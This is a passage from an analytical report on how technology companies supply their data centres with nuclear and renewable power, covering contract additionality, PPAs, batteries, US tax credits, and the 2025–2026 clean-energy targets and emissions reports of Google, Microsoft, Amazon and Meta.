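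The middle case is about 1.6% of the 1,000 TWh that data centres may use in 2030, and about 3% of the growth since 2025. On-site gas plants could supply five to ten times as much. Utilities and governments, especially in China, are also building reactors for other reasons. Those reactors would add to data centres' nuclear supply through the grid, but they have little to do with technology companies' contracts.

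Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the United States will have to build and restart reactors as well as upgrade them. That is clearly right for the 2030s, but restarts and uprates are nearly the only ways to add nuclear power by Guterres's deadline.

### The dispute over buying from running plants

Critics object that contracts with running nuclear plants move clean power from other customers to data centres. Suppose a new data centre draws a constant 1,000 MW on a grid where gas plants meet any extra demand, emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its owner signs a contract for 1,000 MW from a reactor that already runs. Because the reactor can't produce more, gas plants generate another 1,000 MW, and the grid's emissions rise by 3.5 million tonnes a year. Emissions would have risen by the same amount without the contract, but the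 contract lets the company report carbon-free electricity in place of the reactor's other customers.

The contract in this example lets the buyer claim the electricity without physically receiving it. Amazon's original deal with Talen came closer to physical delivery. In 2024 the companies planned to connect servers directly to the Susquehanna plant, and other utilities complained that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. FERC rejected an expansion of the arrangement that November. In June 2025 the companies signed a new deal that sends the power through the grid.

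Buyers reply that their money keeps reactors open. If the reactor in the example would have closed without the contract, gas plants would have replaced its output too, so the contract prevents 3.5 million tonnes of emissions a year. If the chance of closure was one in five, the expected saving is about 0.7 million tonnes a year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely closure was.

American reactors used to be at real risk of closing. Cheap gas and flat electricity demand closed about a dozen between 2013 and 2021, including the two that Microsoft and Google are now paying to reopen. Clinton, the Illinois plant contracted to supply Meta, nearly closed in 2017 and survived on a state subsidy that ends in 2027. Meta's contract begins when the subsidy ends, so it is the most convincing case of a company keeping a plant open.

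The argument is weaker for most of the other plants. Electricity demand and prices have risen, and through 2032 a federal tax credit supports existing reactors when prices are low. An owner that can profit from reopening a closed reactor is unlikely to shut a working one nearby. Calvert Cliffs is already licensed until 2034 and 2036, so Amazon's contract saves no carbon-free electricity before then. If the contract leads Constellation to renew the licences, it could keep 1,790 MW running for another 20 years.

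The claim that contracts pay for upgrades is easier to accept. Uprates became rarer when demand was flat and gas was cheap, and the NRC approved only 33 between 2011 and 2020. They are now returning as large buyers sign contracts. Walton (2026) reported in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* that Constellation's deals with Google and Amazon, signed within a week of each other, support almost 1.1 GW. Government support may also be part of the reason. The Energy Department has offered Vistra up to $4.2 billion for uprates and modernisation at the plants in Meta's deal, but Vistra must meet several conditions to receive the money, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE offers Vistra loan for reactor upgrades and uprates* (2026).

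A contract can therefore be partly additional. One rough test is to ask what share of the capacity is new:

| Deal | Additional share of contracted capacity |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crane | 100% |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 28% |
| Google, Constellation | 25% |
| Meta, Vistra | 17% |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 0% |

The test gives too little credit to a contract that prevents a closure, but it doesn't require guessing what a plant's owner would have done without it. By this measure, Google could fairly say that its Constellation deals add 890 MW of nuclear capacity, but it would be much less fair to count all 3,590 MW as supply for new data centres.

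Household bills are a separate issue. Corio says that other customers will pay nothing for the Constellation uprates and that the Georgia deal will benefit them by about $900 million. Oracle says its Point Beach contract would cover about $300 million in rising costs that Wisconsin customers would otherwise pay. These are the buyers' own figures for the contracts, and they don't account for the data centres' demand, which can raise prices for everyone else on the grid.

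### Does nuclear power answer the call?

On the wording, no, because nuclear power isn't renewable.

The argument for counting nuclear power anyway is that Guterres wanted data centres off fossil fuels, and a reactor does that as well as a wind farm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 median estimates, which include mining and construction, were 12 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power, 11 for onshore wind, 48 for large solar farms and 490 for efficient gas plants. A company that already buys solar power could use nuclear power for its remaining hours, without gas or very large batteries. Reactors also use little land, and land use was one of the impacts Guterres wanted companies to disclose.

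In the text agreed at the COP28 UN climate summit in 2023, governments called for faster deployment of low-emission technologies, including nuclear power. They listed renewables separately and set a goal of tripling renewable capacity, but set no such goal for nuclear. A group of governments also pledged at the summit to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, and Amazon later backed the pledge, but it was voluntary and outside the agreed text. Governments at the UN have therefore endorsed nuclear power as a climate measure, but separately from the renewables Guterres called for.

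Guterres's argument about energy security applies only partly to nuclear power. A reactor needs refuelling only every 18 months to two years, so a blocked shipping lane matters much less than it does for gas. But Kemmerer's delay shows that a foreign war can hold up nuclear fuel too. Opponents of nuclear power would also cite radioactive waste, the risk of accidents and the cost of new reactors, none of which depends on a plant's carbon emissions.

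If the aim is to cut emissions, it makes sense to credit companies for restarts and uprates, and for new reactors when they open. Crediting them for plants that were already running would be a mistake, unless the owner can show that it was about to close them. The 6.9 GW of existing capacity in the table would cover about 54 TWh of data centres' consumption a year, more than three times what the deals are likely to add by 2030. Companies could claim that electricity while gas plants met the new demand.

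## Renewable power purchases and batteries

Technology companies have contracted for far more solar and wind power than nuclear, and these purchases count as the "renewable" power Guterres requested. Most are power purchase agreements (PPAs), which help developers build wind and solar farms but rarely supply power to the data centres.

### How a PPA works

A power purchase agreement (PPA) sets the price of one plant's electricity, usually for 10 to 20 years. In a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity where the plant feeds it into the grid, and a utility or trader delivers the same amount to the buyer's site. The plant and the site must therefore be on connected grids.

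A virtual PPA is purely financial. The plant sells its electricity on its local market, and the data centre keeps buying from its own utility. The two parties then settle the difference between the market price and the price they agreed:

*Buyer's payment to the plant = (fixed price − market price) × electricity generated*

If the result is negative, the plant pays the buyer. At a fixed price of $50 per MWh, the payments look like this:

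| Market price | Settlement per MWh | What the plant ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | Buyer pays the plant $15 | $50 |
| $50 | Nobody pays | $50 |
| $60 | Plant pays the buyer $10 | $50 |
| −$10 | Buyer pays the plant $60 | $50 |

Joule Post's *Power Purchase Agreements Now Finance 55.9 GW of Clean Power a Year* (2026) explains that the contract is useful to a developer because the developer can borrow against the steady $50. Suppose a solar farm generates 200,000 MWh a year. It earns $10 million with the contract, but without one a cautious bank might assume a market price of $25 and an income of $5 million. If the bank wants income to exceed loan repayments by 30%, the farm can afford repayments of $7.7 million a year with the contract and $3.8 million without it, so the contract roughly doubles what the developer can borrow.

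The buyer gets some protection against high prices only if prices at the plant and at the data centre move together. If power sells for $20 at midday in Texas and $80 at night in Virginia, a company with a Texas solar contract and Virginia servers pays $30 on the contract and $80 for its power. Negative prices, shown in the last row of the table, are also a real risk. They occur when a grid has more solar or wind power than it can use, and buyers increasingly insist on clauses that suspend payments in those hours.

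These contracts don't change which plants supply the servers, since the plants under contract may be far from the data centre or generate at the wrong time, as the IEA notes. The buyer does get the claim to the power. When Meta agreed to buy power from a 144 MW Texas solar farm in September 2026, the developer said Meta would receive "exclusive rights to all environmental attributes", including the certificates (DiGangi, 2026, *Meta, Apex Clean Energy agree to 144-MW Texas solar PPA*).

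### Who bought what in 2025 and 2026

Companies worldwide announced power purchase agreements for 55.9 GW of clean power in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025* (2026). This was a tenth less than the year before and the first fall in nearly a decade. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft accounted for 49% of the total. Amazon contracted 10.22 GW, according to ESG Today's *Amazon Invests in 700 MW of New Carbon-Free Energy Projects*, and Meta contracted about the same.

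S&P Global's *Clean energy procurement held up in 2025 with more diversified approaches* (2026) counts 66 GW of clean energy purchases for 2025, down 21%, and half of that was solar. The two firms disagree most about Asia.

| Region, 2025 | BloombergNEF | S&P Global |
|---|---|---|
| United States (S&P Global: North America) | 29.5 GW | 24 GW |
| Europe (BloombergNEF: with the Middle East and Africa) | 17 GW | 15 GW |
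| Asia-Pacific | 6.9 GW | 19 GW |
| World | 55.9 GW | 66 GW |

S&P Global counted 11 GW in India alone, more than BloombergNEF counted in the whole region, so a company's market share depends on which total is used. BloombergNEF leaves out on-site projects and deals that don't meet its minimum requirements, which may explain part of the gap.

Both totals also include nuclear power. Meta and Amazon, the two largest buyers, signed 20.4 GW in 2025, of which 4.7 GW, or nearly a quarter, was nuclear. Without that nuclear power, the four hyperscalers' share of BloombergNEF's total falls from 49% to about 44%. The IEA, which counts only renewables, attributes around 40% of corporate PPAs in 2025 to the whole technology sector.

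In 2025, data centre companies signed renewable PPAs for more than 40 TWh a year, according to the IEA, about 40% of it in the United States. In Europe, the volume rose from about 1.5 TWh in 2021 to nearly 15 TWh in 2025. But data centres' electricity use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025, so the year's new contracts would cover a little over half of that growth, and many of the plants won't open for years.

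Other companies have been leaving the market, and the number of corporate buyers in the United States halved in 2025 to 33 as costs and uncertainty about policy rose. In Europe, a midday glut of solar power has made solar-only contracts less attractive, so buyers are moving to hybrids that combine solar with wind or batteries. BloombergNEF tracked 5.8 GW of hybrid and co-located deals worldwide, about a tenth of the total.

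American buying picked up in 2026. S&P Global's *Solar power purchase contracts dominate first half of 2026* (2026) counts 96 deals for 28.1 GW in six months, up from 22.4 GW in the first half of 2025. Meta signed 9.8 GW and Google 6.5 GW. Solar-only deals made up just over 10 GW and nuclear about 7.5 GW. These figures include purchases by utilities, which BloombergNEF's corporate total doesn't. A Phoenix utility that also serves ordinary customers signed the largest deal, for 3 GW of Arizona solar.

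### Amazon's 700 projects

Amazon says it has the largest carbon-free energy portfolio of any company. In November 2026 its sustainability chief put the portfolio at more than 700 projects and over 40 GW (Hurst, 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*). Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* gives 712 projects and 42 GW as of January 2026. Of those projects, 264 are large solar farms, 109 are wind farms and two are nuclear. The other 337, nearly half the total, are rooftop systems totalling 42 MW, about a thousandth of the portfolio's capacity.

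The 42 GW is the capacity the projects will have "once fully operational", and Amazon doesn't say how much of it is already running. Amazon lists 131 TWh of annual carbon-free production among its achievements for 2025, but this is most likely the expected output of the whole portfolio once every project is running. Amazon says the finished portfolio could power 13 million American homes, and 131 TWh split among that many homes is about 10 MWh each, roughly what a typical American home uses in a year.

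It is also unclear how much of Amazon's 42 GW isn't renewable. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) describes it all as solar and wind, but Amazon's list includes the two nuclear projects. S&P Global could trace about 35 GW of large solar and wind farms. If the other 7 GW were all nuclear, a sixth of the portfolio would not meet Guterres's call for renewable power. The true share may be smaller, since S&P Global could have missed some solar and wind farms. S&P Global separately counts 8.2 GW of nuclear power in Amazon's plans, more than 5 GW of it from reactors that X-energy has yet to build.

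Few of Amazon's solar farms can supply power after dark. Fifteen, with 2.3 GW of capacity, have batteries.

### Solar, geothermal and batteries for particular data centres

Some newer deals tie a group of plants to a particular data centre. In October 2025 Google signed a PPA with the utility Entergy Arkansas that supports 600 MW of solar and 350 MW of batteries to supply a data centre development, according to S&P Global. If the solar farm averages a fifth of its maximum output, it generates enough over a year for a data centre that draws a constant 120 MW. If the batteries can run for four hours at full output, as is common, they would hold 1,400 MWh, about three quarters of what that data centre would use in 16 hours of darkness. A larger data centre would rely on the rest of the utility's supply for much of the night.

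Amazon's 700 MW of projects for future data centres in Nevada combine solar and batteries with geothermal power, which comes from wells drilled into hot rock. Unlike solar farms, geothermal plants run day and night. A 150 MW geothermal plant running 90% of the time generates about 1.2 TWh a year, slightly more than the 600 MW solar project in Arkansas does. Google has agreed to buy up to 150 MW of new geothermal capacity from Ormat, and Meta the same amount from Sage Geosystems.

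Geothermal power is probably the best renewable match for a data centre, but there is very little of it. Conventional plants need natural reservoirs of hot water, which are rare. Sage and its competitors instead fracture hot, dry rock and pump water through it. This could work in many more places, but the IEA expected the first commercial project to start supplying electricity only in 2026 or 2027.

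Hardly any of these plants are beside the servers. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site supply, because they take more land than gas and can't run on demand. Supplying a constant gigawatt from solar would take about 5 GW of panels, covering at least 100 square kilometres. Developers also like to build near cities. The IEA examined 21 giant American AI data centres and found that 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 people. Google's Texas Panhandle complex, which pairs a data centre with wind, solar, storage and gas, is unusual partly because it has the space.

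Batteries are easier to add. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of longer-running batteries on site by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. Martucci (2026) reports in *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%* that hyperscalers' interest in storage at or near their sites turned into firm orders in 2026, and that BloombergNEF raised its forecast for US storage by 30%.

Most of these batteries won't make a data centre's supply renewable, because they store whatever power is on the grid. Many are meant to smooth sudden jumps in AI servers' demand. In one case the IEA cites, a group of servers went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, far faster than any gas turbine can respond. The batteries are also small for supplying power through the night. Storage installed worldwide in 2025 totalled 112 GW and 307 GWh, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF ups BESS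 forecast as renewables add resilience*, enough to run at full output for less than three hours on average.

### Moving the work to suit the supply

A data centre can also use less power when renewable power is scarce. Since 2020, Google has moved non-urgent tasks, such as processing videos, to hours or sites with cleaner electricity. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during a peak in grid demand, while the most urgent jobs kept running.

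This can help a data centre connect sooner, because some grid operators offer earlier connections to customers who accept occasional cuts in supply. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new plants if those customers could cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%.

A 0.25% cut is far smaller than the cuts needed to follow solar output. Thomas's revenue estimate for AI data centres works out at $1,100–1,400 for every MWh they use, and an owner will pay almost any normal electricity price before switching off servers that earn that much. Delaying work that can wait costs much less, but only if the company has spare servers to catch up on later. Flexible demand can therefore help on a hot evening, but it is unlikely to make up for low wind and solar output during a calm, cloudy week.

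### What constant renewable supply costs

Guterres presented renewables as the cheapest and fastest source of new power. Whether they are the cheapest for a data centre depends on the price of supplying it with power at night.

Take the earlier example of a solar farm that runs for six hours a day, with a battery for the other eighteen. Suppose solar power costs $50 per MWh and the battery costs $150,000 for each MWh it holds, or about $15,000 a year including interest. If the battery discharges 350 times a year, storage adds $43 to each MWh delivered. Losing 15% of the stored energy raises the cost of the solar power itself to $59, so a night-time MWh costs about $102. The average over the whole day is:

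*(0.25 × $50) + (0.75 × $102) ≈ $89 per MWh*

That figure assumes every day is equally sunny. Studies that use actual weather get somewhat higher figures for sunny places. *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (2024), by researchers at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids, modelled data centres in the American Southwest with no grid connection. Gas turbines alone cost about $86 per MWh, while a system that met 90% of demand with solar and batteries and the rest with gas cost about $109. The research group Ember estimated in 2025 that solar and batteries could cover 97% of a constant load in Las Vegas for $104 per MWh. Solar and batteries do much worse in cloudier places.

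A company on a grid can combine wind and solar power from many places. The IEA finds that such portfolios, with batteries, can match up to 80% of demand hour by hour for about the same cost as matching total demand over the year. Getting close to 100% costs more, so following the call for "every data centre with renewable energy" literally would be more expensive than using mostly renewable power.

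The extra cost is small for an AI company, though. The difference between $86 and $109 per MWh comes to about $200,000 a year for each megawatt, or roughly 2% of the revenue in Thomas's estimate. Gas may not even be cheaper. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power costs $180–220 per MWh in the United States if the turbines are available only 85% of the time, because the owner has to buy so many spares. Grid power for large industrial customers can cost as little as $60 per MWh in states such as Texas and Louisiana.

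Builders can finish a large solar farm in a year or two, while a buyer may wait five years or more for a large gas turbine. But a solar farm that feeds the grid needs its own connection, and the data centre needs one too. Where both would have to wait for those connections, on-site gas engines can provide power sooner.

### Why the last few per cent cost most

The last batteries a company buys cost just as much as the first, but it uses them only in the worst weather rather than every night.

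*Storage cost per MWh delivered = yearly cost of the battery ÷ number of times it discharges in a year*

| How often the battery discharges fully | Storage cost per MWh delivered |
|---|---|
| 350 times a year | $43 |
| 50 times a year | $300 |
| 5 times a year | $3,000 |

Extra solar panels have the same problem. A solar farm large enough to power a data centre through a dark week in December produces far more than the data centre can use in June, and the owner may have no buyer for the surplus.

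Gas is hard to beat for these rare shortages because a generator can run for as long as it has fuel. Supplying one megawatt through a five-day lull would take 120 MWh of batteries, at about $1.8 million a year. A one-megawatt gas generator that cost $2,000 per kilowatt to build would cost about $200,000 a year plus fuel. Using gas for only the last 10% would still remove most of the emissions.

Cheaper long-running batteries could replace the gas. The IEA reports that a data centre operator has agreed to the largest battery project by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. This appears to be Google's project with the utility Xcel Energy in Minnesota, a 300 MW battery designed to run for 100 hours. It stores energy by rusting iron, and its maker, Form Energy, is aiming for a tenth of the cost of lithium batteries. At that price, the five-day battery above would cost about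 as much as the gas generator, although iron batteries waste more of the electricity put into them. By 2026, BloombergNEF had not seen enough demand for such batteries to include them in its long-term grid model.

### Queues, neighbours and tariffs

Developers of wind and solar farms have to wait for a grid connection, just as data centres do. Amazon complains in a sponsored article, *How we’re using less, doing more and investing where it counts*, that connection timelines delay projects. Even a connected farm can lose income, because the grid operator orders it to cut its output when the lines out of the area are full.

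Some governments link data centres' grid connections to new power generation. BloombergNEF says Ireland's rules will probably lead data centres to invest in gas plants, but the rules also require data centres to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power. Many American regions let a developer connect faster by paying for new generation of any kind, including gas.

Permitting problems or local opposition can stop a project even if it has a buyer and a grid connection. Wind farms usually face more opposition than solar farms because people object to the sight and noise of turbines. This is a problem for data centres because they need power at night, when wind often blows but solar panels produce nothing. In July 2025 the US Interior Department also began requiring senior political appointees to review the wind and solar permits it controls.

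Equipment is also getting more expensive. American solar PPA prices rose 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global. Penrod (2026) reports in *Solar PPA prices jump 5% in Q3, mainly on new trade tariffs* that they rose another 5% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of new tariffs, while wind prices held roughly steady.

### The end of US tax credits for wind and solar

A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ends the federal tax credits for wind and solar years earlier than planned. What a project gets depends on when construction began:

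| Construction began | Deadline for the credit |
|---|---|
| In 2025 | Usually in operation by the end of 2029 |
| Between 1 January and 4 July 2026 | Usually in operation by the end of 2030 |
| After 4 July 2026 | In operation by the end of 2027 |

Wind and solar developers rushed to start projects before the deadline of 4 July 2026. Shortly before that date, a court threw out some of the tax agency's guidance for these projects, but Acharya (2026), in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, expected little disruption. Many large solar developers had prepared well in advance, according to Marshall (2026), in *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out*. Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026) reports that wind turbine orders between April and June were the highest in three years.

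The law has therefore done less damage so far than many people expected. American clean power additions are heading for records, driven by data centres and the credits, according to BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026). An MIT study estimated that 74% of the new clean capacity expected under the previous law would still go ahead, including 82% of large-scale solar (DiGangi, *IRA clean energy gains mostly on track despite OBBBA, says MIT study*, 2026). But developers rushing to beat the deadline are starting projects they might otherwise have started later, so record additions now are weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

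Projects that began in the first half of 2026 have until about the end of 2030 to open, which fits Guterres's deadline. Hyperscalers can therefore still sign contracts with subsidised wind and solar farms that would count towards his target. Projects that miss their milestones risk losing the subsidy, according to Power Technology's *US tax credit transition to reshape wind and solar outlook, GlobalData says* (2026).

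Later projects will need higher prices. The production credit is worth around $30 per MWh for ten years, or about $20 spread over a 20-year contract, so a farm that could have accepted $50 might now need $70. For a data centre that buys as much power as it uses, the extra $20 comes to about $175,000 a year per megawatt. A hyperscaler can afford that, but a supermarket chain or a car maker may buy cheap certificates instead.

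Batteries and geothermal plants keep their credits into the 2030s, which should help companies that want power at night. But battery projects must limit their use of Chinese components to qualify, and China has about 99% of the world's capacity to make the most common type of grid battery.

In its April 2026 report, the IEA expects renewables to generate 360 TWh for data centres in 2030, a little over a third of their electricity. That is about 50 TWh less than its projection a year earlier implied. The IEA expects gas to generate around 340 TWh, more than double the current amount.

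## Company targets and reported results in mid-2026

Most large data centre companies already had a target for cleaner electricity when Guterres spoke on 23 June 2026. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft said they had met one, but those targets required only annual matching. Google's target required hourly matching, which is much harder to achieve.

In the table, "unclear" means that the wording of the target doesn't settle whether it covers data centres the company rents.

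| Company | Target year | What counts | Matching | Leased data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2030 | Carbon-free | Hourly | Apparently covered |
| Microsoft | 2025, reported as met | Renewable | Annual | Covered |
| Microsoft | 2030, in doubt | Carbon-free | Hourly | Unclear |
| Amazon | 2025, reported as met since 2023 | Renewable | Annual | Unclear |
| Meta | Every year, reported as met since 2020 | "Clean and renewable" | Annual | Unclear |
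| Oracle | 2025 | Renewable | Annual | Unclear |
| Tencent | 2030 | Renewable | Annual | Unclear |
| Alibaba (cloud business) | 2030 | "Clean" | Annual | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | None published | – | – | – |

Google set its target in 2020 and applied it to its "entire business", according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. Oracle, Tencent and Alibaba made their pledges in 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom.

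*Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) explains that Amazon's target for purchased electricity expired in 2025. When Guterres spoke, the company had no electricity target for 2030, only its goal of net-zero emissions by 2040. It set a new electricity target in November.

Meta aims to keep matching its annual electricity use with "clean and renewable energy", a term that could include nuclear power. It also plans to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% between 2021 and the end of 2031.

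None of these targets combined renewable energy, hourly matching and every data centre. Google's came closest, but it allows nuclear power.

### Did Microsoft drop its hourly goal?

In 2021, Microsoft set a goal of matching all its electricity use with carbon-free energy in every hour by 2030. On 6 May 2026, seven weeks before Guterres's speech, Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that the company was considering delaying or abandoning the goal, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions. Bloomberg described the goal as matching use with renewable energy, but Plautz (2026), in *The data center clean energy debate gets granular*, used the term "carbon-free", which fits Microsoft's announcement.

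Marsh and Ford (2026) reported in *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* that Microsoft had not yet made a final decision. A spokesperson said the company was looking for ways to maintain its annual goal, but did not comment on the hourly one. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that executives had considered shelving the hourly goal, but it reported no decision.

The goal was therefore probably still in place when Guterres spoke, but Microsoft was no longer defending it in public. Dropping the goal would not affect the company's claim to be 100% renewable, because that claim is based on annual matching.

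### Google: a steady share of a growing total

Google, Microsoft and Amazon published environmental reports within about two weeks of Guterres's speech. The reports cover periods before the speech, so they can't show any response to it.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2025 |
| Electricity use | 43.6 TWh, up 37% | 37.0 TWh, up 24% | Not disclosed |
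| Market-based Scope 2 emissions | Down 3% | Up 945% | Up 34% |
| Total emissions | Up 18% | Up 25% | Up 16% |

Google's electricity total comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Google's emissions rose 18%, the largest increase it has ever reported. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the manufacture of chips and servers.

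Data centres used 42 TWh of Google's electricity. Carbon-free energy covered 65% of that on an hourly basis, down from 66% in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). This figure includes carbon-free power already on the local grid as well as power Google buys. It also includes nuclear power, so the renewable share is lower.

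A fall of one percentage point sounds trivial, but Google's data centres used 38% more electricity than the year before. The amount without carbon-free cover therefore grew much faster than the share suggests:

| Google's data centres | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | about 30.3 TWh | 42 TWh |
| Covered hour by hour | about 20.0 TWh | about 27.3 TWh |
| Not covered | about 10.3 TWh | about 14.7 TWh |

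Google covered about 7 TWh more electricity in a single year, but its uncovered electricity still rose by over 40%, to the equivalent of a constant draw of about 1.7 gigawatts. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions fell over the same period because they depend on annual matching.

Regional figures also differed widely from the global average. In Asia-Pacific, carbon-free energy covered only 13% of Google's data centre electricity. S&P Global attributes this partly to a shortage of land for solar and wind farms in places such as Singapore and Taiwan.

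S&P Global expects Google's data centre capacity to grow by more than 55% by 2030. If electricity use also grew by 55%, Google would have to cover about 65 TWh hour by hour to meet its target, compared with 27 TWh in 2025. Google hasn't withdrawn the target, but it acknowledges in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its climate goals are "getting harder" to reach because it is building AI infrastructure faster than the grid is getting cleaner.

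### Microsoft: why reported emissions rose tenfold

Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose from 0.26 million tonnes to 2.71 million, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Its location-based emissions rose 21%, from 9.96 million to 12.03 million, slightly less than its electricity use rose. The grids that supply Microsoft therefore became a little cleaner on average, and nearly all of the tenfold rise in market-based emissions comes from a change in what the company buys.

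In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying certificates on short-term contracts from existing plants. Such certificates had covered at least a fifth of its electricity the year before. Its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, told Axios for *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) that the company would instead fund new carbon-free supply. That is a good decision if the money does go to new plants, though it made Microsoft's reported emissions far higher. Because the earlier, lower figures relied on those certificates, they were a very poor measure of how much carbon-free generation Microsoft had caused.

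Despite the jump, Microsoft says it matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy. In *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*, Nakagawa and Walsh announced that the company had met this target. On-site generation and contracts covered 34.5 TWh, or 93% of its consumption. For the rest, Microsoft counted renewable power already in its utilities' supply mix. This includes renewables that state policies require utilities to buy, according to Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026).

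The regional figures show how a global match can coexist with millions of tonnes of emissions.

| Region | Electricity | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 TWh | 6,274,000 tonnes | 1,232 tonnes |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 2,535,000 tonnes | 624,000 tonnes |
| Asia | 5.5 TWh | 3,140,000 tonnes | 2,049,000 tonnes |
| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | 81,000 tonnes | 34,000 tonnes |

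In North America, contracts reduce more than six million tonnes to almost nothing. In Asia, they remove only about a third. Since Microsoft uses average grid figures for unmatched electricity there, its emissions give a rough idea of how much remained unmatched:

*2.05 million tonnes ÷ 0.57 tonnes per MWh ≈ 3.6 TWh*

But the worldwide gap between Microsoft's contracts and its consumption was only 2.5 TWh, so contracts in other regions must have exceeded consumption there by at least 1 TWh, offsetting part of the shortfall in Asia. This is acceptable for a global annual target, but it wouldn't satisfy Guterres's call for renewable energy at "every data centre".

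Microsoft's wider goal is to be carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. By its own method, its total emissions were 20.3 million tonnes, 58% above their 2020 level. Nakagawa declined to directly confirm to Axios that the company was still on track. She defended its plans for gas-powered data centres in Texas and West Virginia as a way to bring power online quickly.

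### Amazon: five times more emissions by location

Amazon emitted 80.9 million tonnes in 2025, up 16% from 69.6 million in 2024 and 58% from 51.2 million in 2019, according to Newsday's *Amazon's standard-bearer act on climate is wearing thin* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column. These totals include the company's delivery business, so they are a poor measure of its data centres' emissions, and Amazon publishes no separate figure for its cloud division (Trellis).

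Purchased electricity accounts for about 5% of Amazon's total emissions, or roughly 4 million tonnes, on the market-based method. Amazon reports a location-based figure of 21.82 million tonnes in its assured greenhouse gas statement, more than five times as much. If Amazon matches all its electricity with renewable energy, the 4 million tonnes most likely remain because, as at Microsoft, its contracts exceed local use in some regions and fall short in others.

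The location-based figure also allows a rough estimate of the electricity total that Amazon withholds. If its grids had the same average carbon intensity as Microsoft's, the calculation would be:

*21.82 million tonnes ÷ 0.325 tonnes per MWh ≈ 67 TWh*

On that estimate, Amazon would use far more electricity than either Google or Microsoft. The estimate covers warehouses and electric vans as well as data centres, and the true figure could easily be 10 TWh higher or lower, depending on where Amazon's servers are.

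Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told McDonnell that data centre construction would keep pushing the company's emissions up for years (*Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*, 2026). The Newsday column cites BloombergNEF figures showing that Amazon has ordered 11.7 GW of on-site gas power for delivery by 2031, more than any other company. A company that uses annual matching can still place such orders.

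### Meta's later report

Meta publishes its figures later in the year than the other three companies, so its latest detailed disclosures in mid-2026 were from 2025. Its *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* claims that Meta has had net-zero emissions in its operations since 2020 and that it fully matches its electricity use.

On 20 November 2026, Barrett (2026) reported in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* that Meta was reconsidering one of its biggest climate promises, presumably its aim of net-zero emissions across its supply chain in 2030. Meta could drop that aim and still match its electricity use every year, since much of its footprint comes from making equipment and constructing buildings.

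### Which companies disclose most

In July 2026, Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, compared the four hyperscalers' disclosures for Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. He ranked Meta first, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon last.

The ranking assesses what companies disclose, not how well they perform. De Vries-Gao checked whether each company reports its electricity use, its data centres' energy and water efficiency, figures for individual locations, and the water that power plants use to generate its electricity.

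- **Meta** is the only one to report the water used to generate its electricity. From its 2025 disclosures, de Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the water used at its data centres.
- **Google** publishes strong energy-efficiency figures but no company-wide figure for water efficiency. It argues that an average would hide local differences. De Vries-Gao estimates that Google would come last on that measure.
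- **Microsoft** began publishing electricity and water use by location in 2026, which he called "a significant improvement in transparency".
- **Amazon** reports the best water efficiency of the four but the fewest measures overall, and it omits total electricity use.

Meta's first place depends on a report from the previous year, so it isn't quite comparable with the other rankings. Amazon's last place is easier to defend because the company doesn't publish its total electricity use, so nobody outside it can check its claim to match all of that use or calculate its carbon emissions per megawatt-hour.

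Water used in power generation is the most disputed item on the list. Peter Gleick of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that holding technology companies responsible for it is "probably not totally fair", though he considered it a legitimate question. Guterres's initiative hasn't settled the issue. Hurst said Amazon would like a single reporting standard, but the company could publish its electricity use without one.

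### What Microsoft's local figures reveal

Microsoft's new table covers 29 locations where it owns data centres. Six of them show how much the figures vary.

| Location | Electricity | Average draw | Water withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
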